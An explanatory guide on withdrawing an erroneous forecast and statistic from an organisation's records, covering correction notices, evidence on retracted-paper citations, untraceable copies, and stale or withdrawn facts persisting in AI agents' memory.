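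The planner has to confirm that the new forecast starts from 12,600, because a successful rerun doesn't prove that the inputs were right. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a check of format alone had a false-pass rate of 88.6%. Even attempting every feasible repair after a fact was corrected restored only 48.8% of the candidates on one benchmark and 35.6% on the other. The rest stayed withdrawn, so an organisation should expect to retire some outputs without replacing them.

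A person needs to review the budget decision. Suppose the committee approved six posts in March, and the department then didn't replace a clerk who left. Software can work out that the new forecast implies seven posts, but it can't tell how much the old forecast influenced the committee, which may have wanted to save money anyway. Hiring in April may also cost more than keeping the post would have. The committee should see both forecasts and what the department has already done, then record whether its decision stands. If it does, the minutes should give a reason that doesn't rely on the old forecast.

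### How much a correction notice achieves

A correction notice should state the wrong figure, the right one, the cause and what the reader should now do. For the briefing, it could read: "We told you in February that late payments fell by 3.75%. They rose by 5%. Our data was missing a month. Please stop using the earlier figure, and tell us if you passed it on." The last request matters because recipients may be the only people who know where else the figure went.

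Retracted scientific papers provide the best evidence of what such notices achieve, since citations show who kept using the work. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 papers retracted from 2000 to 2021 with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers before retraction, 0.66 times as many in the year after it, and 0.47 times as many in the second year. This relative drop of nearly two-thirds followed the notices, but the retracted papers still received about two citations each in the second year.

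Studies without a comparison group can make retraction seem less effective at reducing citations. According to *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, 238 of 792 articles had more citations after retraction than before. Some of these may have been retracted early, before they would normally have received most of their citations.

Authors who cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, found that the vast majority of post-retraction citations were favourable, even though the publisher's site carried a clear retraction notice.

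A more prominent label may not help much either. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found no significant difference in later citations between articles with "retraction" in their title and those without it. Many authors probably work from a saved copy or another paper's reference list and never see the label.

Repeated publicity may make citing works more likely to acknowledge a retraction. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* examined citations of the fraudulent paper that linked vaccination to autism, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. Of the works that cited it, 38.2% documented the partial retraction from 2005 to 2010, and 71.7% documented either the partial or the full retraction from 2011 to 2018. Few papers are as notorious, so 71.7% is probably near the upper limit of what retraction notices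 can achieve in science.

*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* lists reasons retracted work stays in use, including unclear marking, notices that are hard to find, delays and missing explanations. A company has an advantage over a journal if it knows who received the briefing, because it can write to each recipient within a day and ask for a reply. That should work better than a notice on a website, though these studies don't measure it.

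Statistical offices generally distinguish scheduled revisions, which reflect late or better data, from corrections of mistakes, and they explain both beside the published figures. This distinction is useful for the 11,550, which needs a correction. If the notice said only "updated data", readers might think the old total had been right when they used it. But a statistical office can correct only its own publications, so anyone who has already copied a figure has to learn of the change and act on it.

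### Copies outside the system

The search can't trace a number that someone retyped. The sales director's briefing appears in the example's records only because the organisation registers briefings and their sources. If the director had read the total from the screen and typed it into a personal spreadsheet, the records would have stopped at the dashboard. A screenshot pasted into a slide is even harder to trace, because a text search won't find the number in it.

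The organisation can still look for copies in other ways. The dashboard's access log lists who opened it between January and April, and all of them should receive the notice. A search of shared drives and email for "11,550" and "3.75%" will find exact copies but miss rounded figures such as "about 11,500" or "down nearly 4%". Text recognition can extend the search to images.

It's easier to prepare for a withdrawal when people first copy the figure. The dashboard can print the date and run identifier inside every chart, so that screenshots include them. An exported spreadsheet can include the identifier beside the total, and a spreadsheet that fetches the current value will also pick up the correction. These measures don't help when someone quotes the figure in a meeting.

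### Withdrawn figures in an agent's memory

Many agents store facts and conclusions for later sessions. If the late-payments agent saved "late payments fell by 3.75%" in January, it could repeat the claim in May even if every table has since been corrected. In one test by Chae and colleagues, agents answered 90.7% of questions correctly when the source was right but an outdated conclusion remained in memory. Removing that conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%.

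Marking a stored fact as withdrawn may not help, because the agent may never see the mark. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with an old policy and its replacement. No system enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some never recorded it, one recorded it where applications couldn't see it, and others didn't apply it when the agent searched.

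Two systems returned both the old and the new policy. One system did this by default and the other after a change to its settings. Both systems always ranked the old policy above the new one, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. In the usual set-up, the agent receives the text of a memory but not its status.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each memory as the agent reads it and holds back any that are withdrawn or conflict with their replacement. The guard can only catch a bad memory if its status is visible or if two facts clearly disagree, so it's safer to delete the wrong figure from the memory the agent searches and keep the only copy in the provenance record.

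Deletion can fail too. *MEME* (2026) tested six memory systems, which on average recalled a fact and then stopped reporting it after a deletion request in only 17% of cases. That figure is low partly because the systems had failed to recall some facts even before the deletion. When a fact changed, they updated a fact that depended on it in only 3% of cases. The best combination, a simple text file managed by Claude Opus 4.7, scored 80% on deletion and 32% on dependent facts in a smaller test set, at about 23 times the usual cost. It did better because the model recorded which facts depended on which and could follow those links when one changed.

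Research on recovery is thin. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Retrieving stored information features in 269 of them, but only 27 offer any form of rollback. The survey distinguishes three kinds:

- Internal rollback restores what the agent has stored, for example by removing the 3.75% fall from its memory.
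- Workflow rollback undoes or offsets the steps of a partly completed task, such as an unfinished update to the forecast.
- External rollback reverses an effect outside the system, such as a payment.

External rollback is the rarest of the three, and refilling the clerk's post would be even harder because no software can do it. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds or what it costs. The figure of 27 is an estimate because two people who classified a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either labelled as rollback. The search ended in June 2026, but it deliberately looked for work on recovery, so such work is probably scarce.

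Copies of a withdrawn output can also remain in users' own AI assistants. Ding and colleagues note that ChatGPT handles deletion separately for saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps. A regional manager who pasted the February briefing into a chat might have to remove it from several of these, so the correction notice should mention copies held in assistants.

### Closing the case

The closure record lists every item the search found, what happened to it, who confirmed the result and when. It also lists the recipients who haven't replied and any copies that nobody could trace. The person who made the corrections has a reason to call the work finished, so someone else should sign the record.

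The case should stay open until the budget committee has recorded its decision. A month later, someone can search the shared drives again for the old figures and ask the agent, in a new session, whether late payments rose or fell. If it answers that they fell by 3.75%, the wrong figure is still stored somewhere the search missed.
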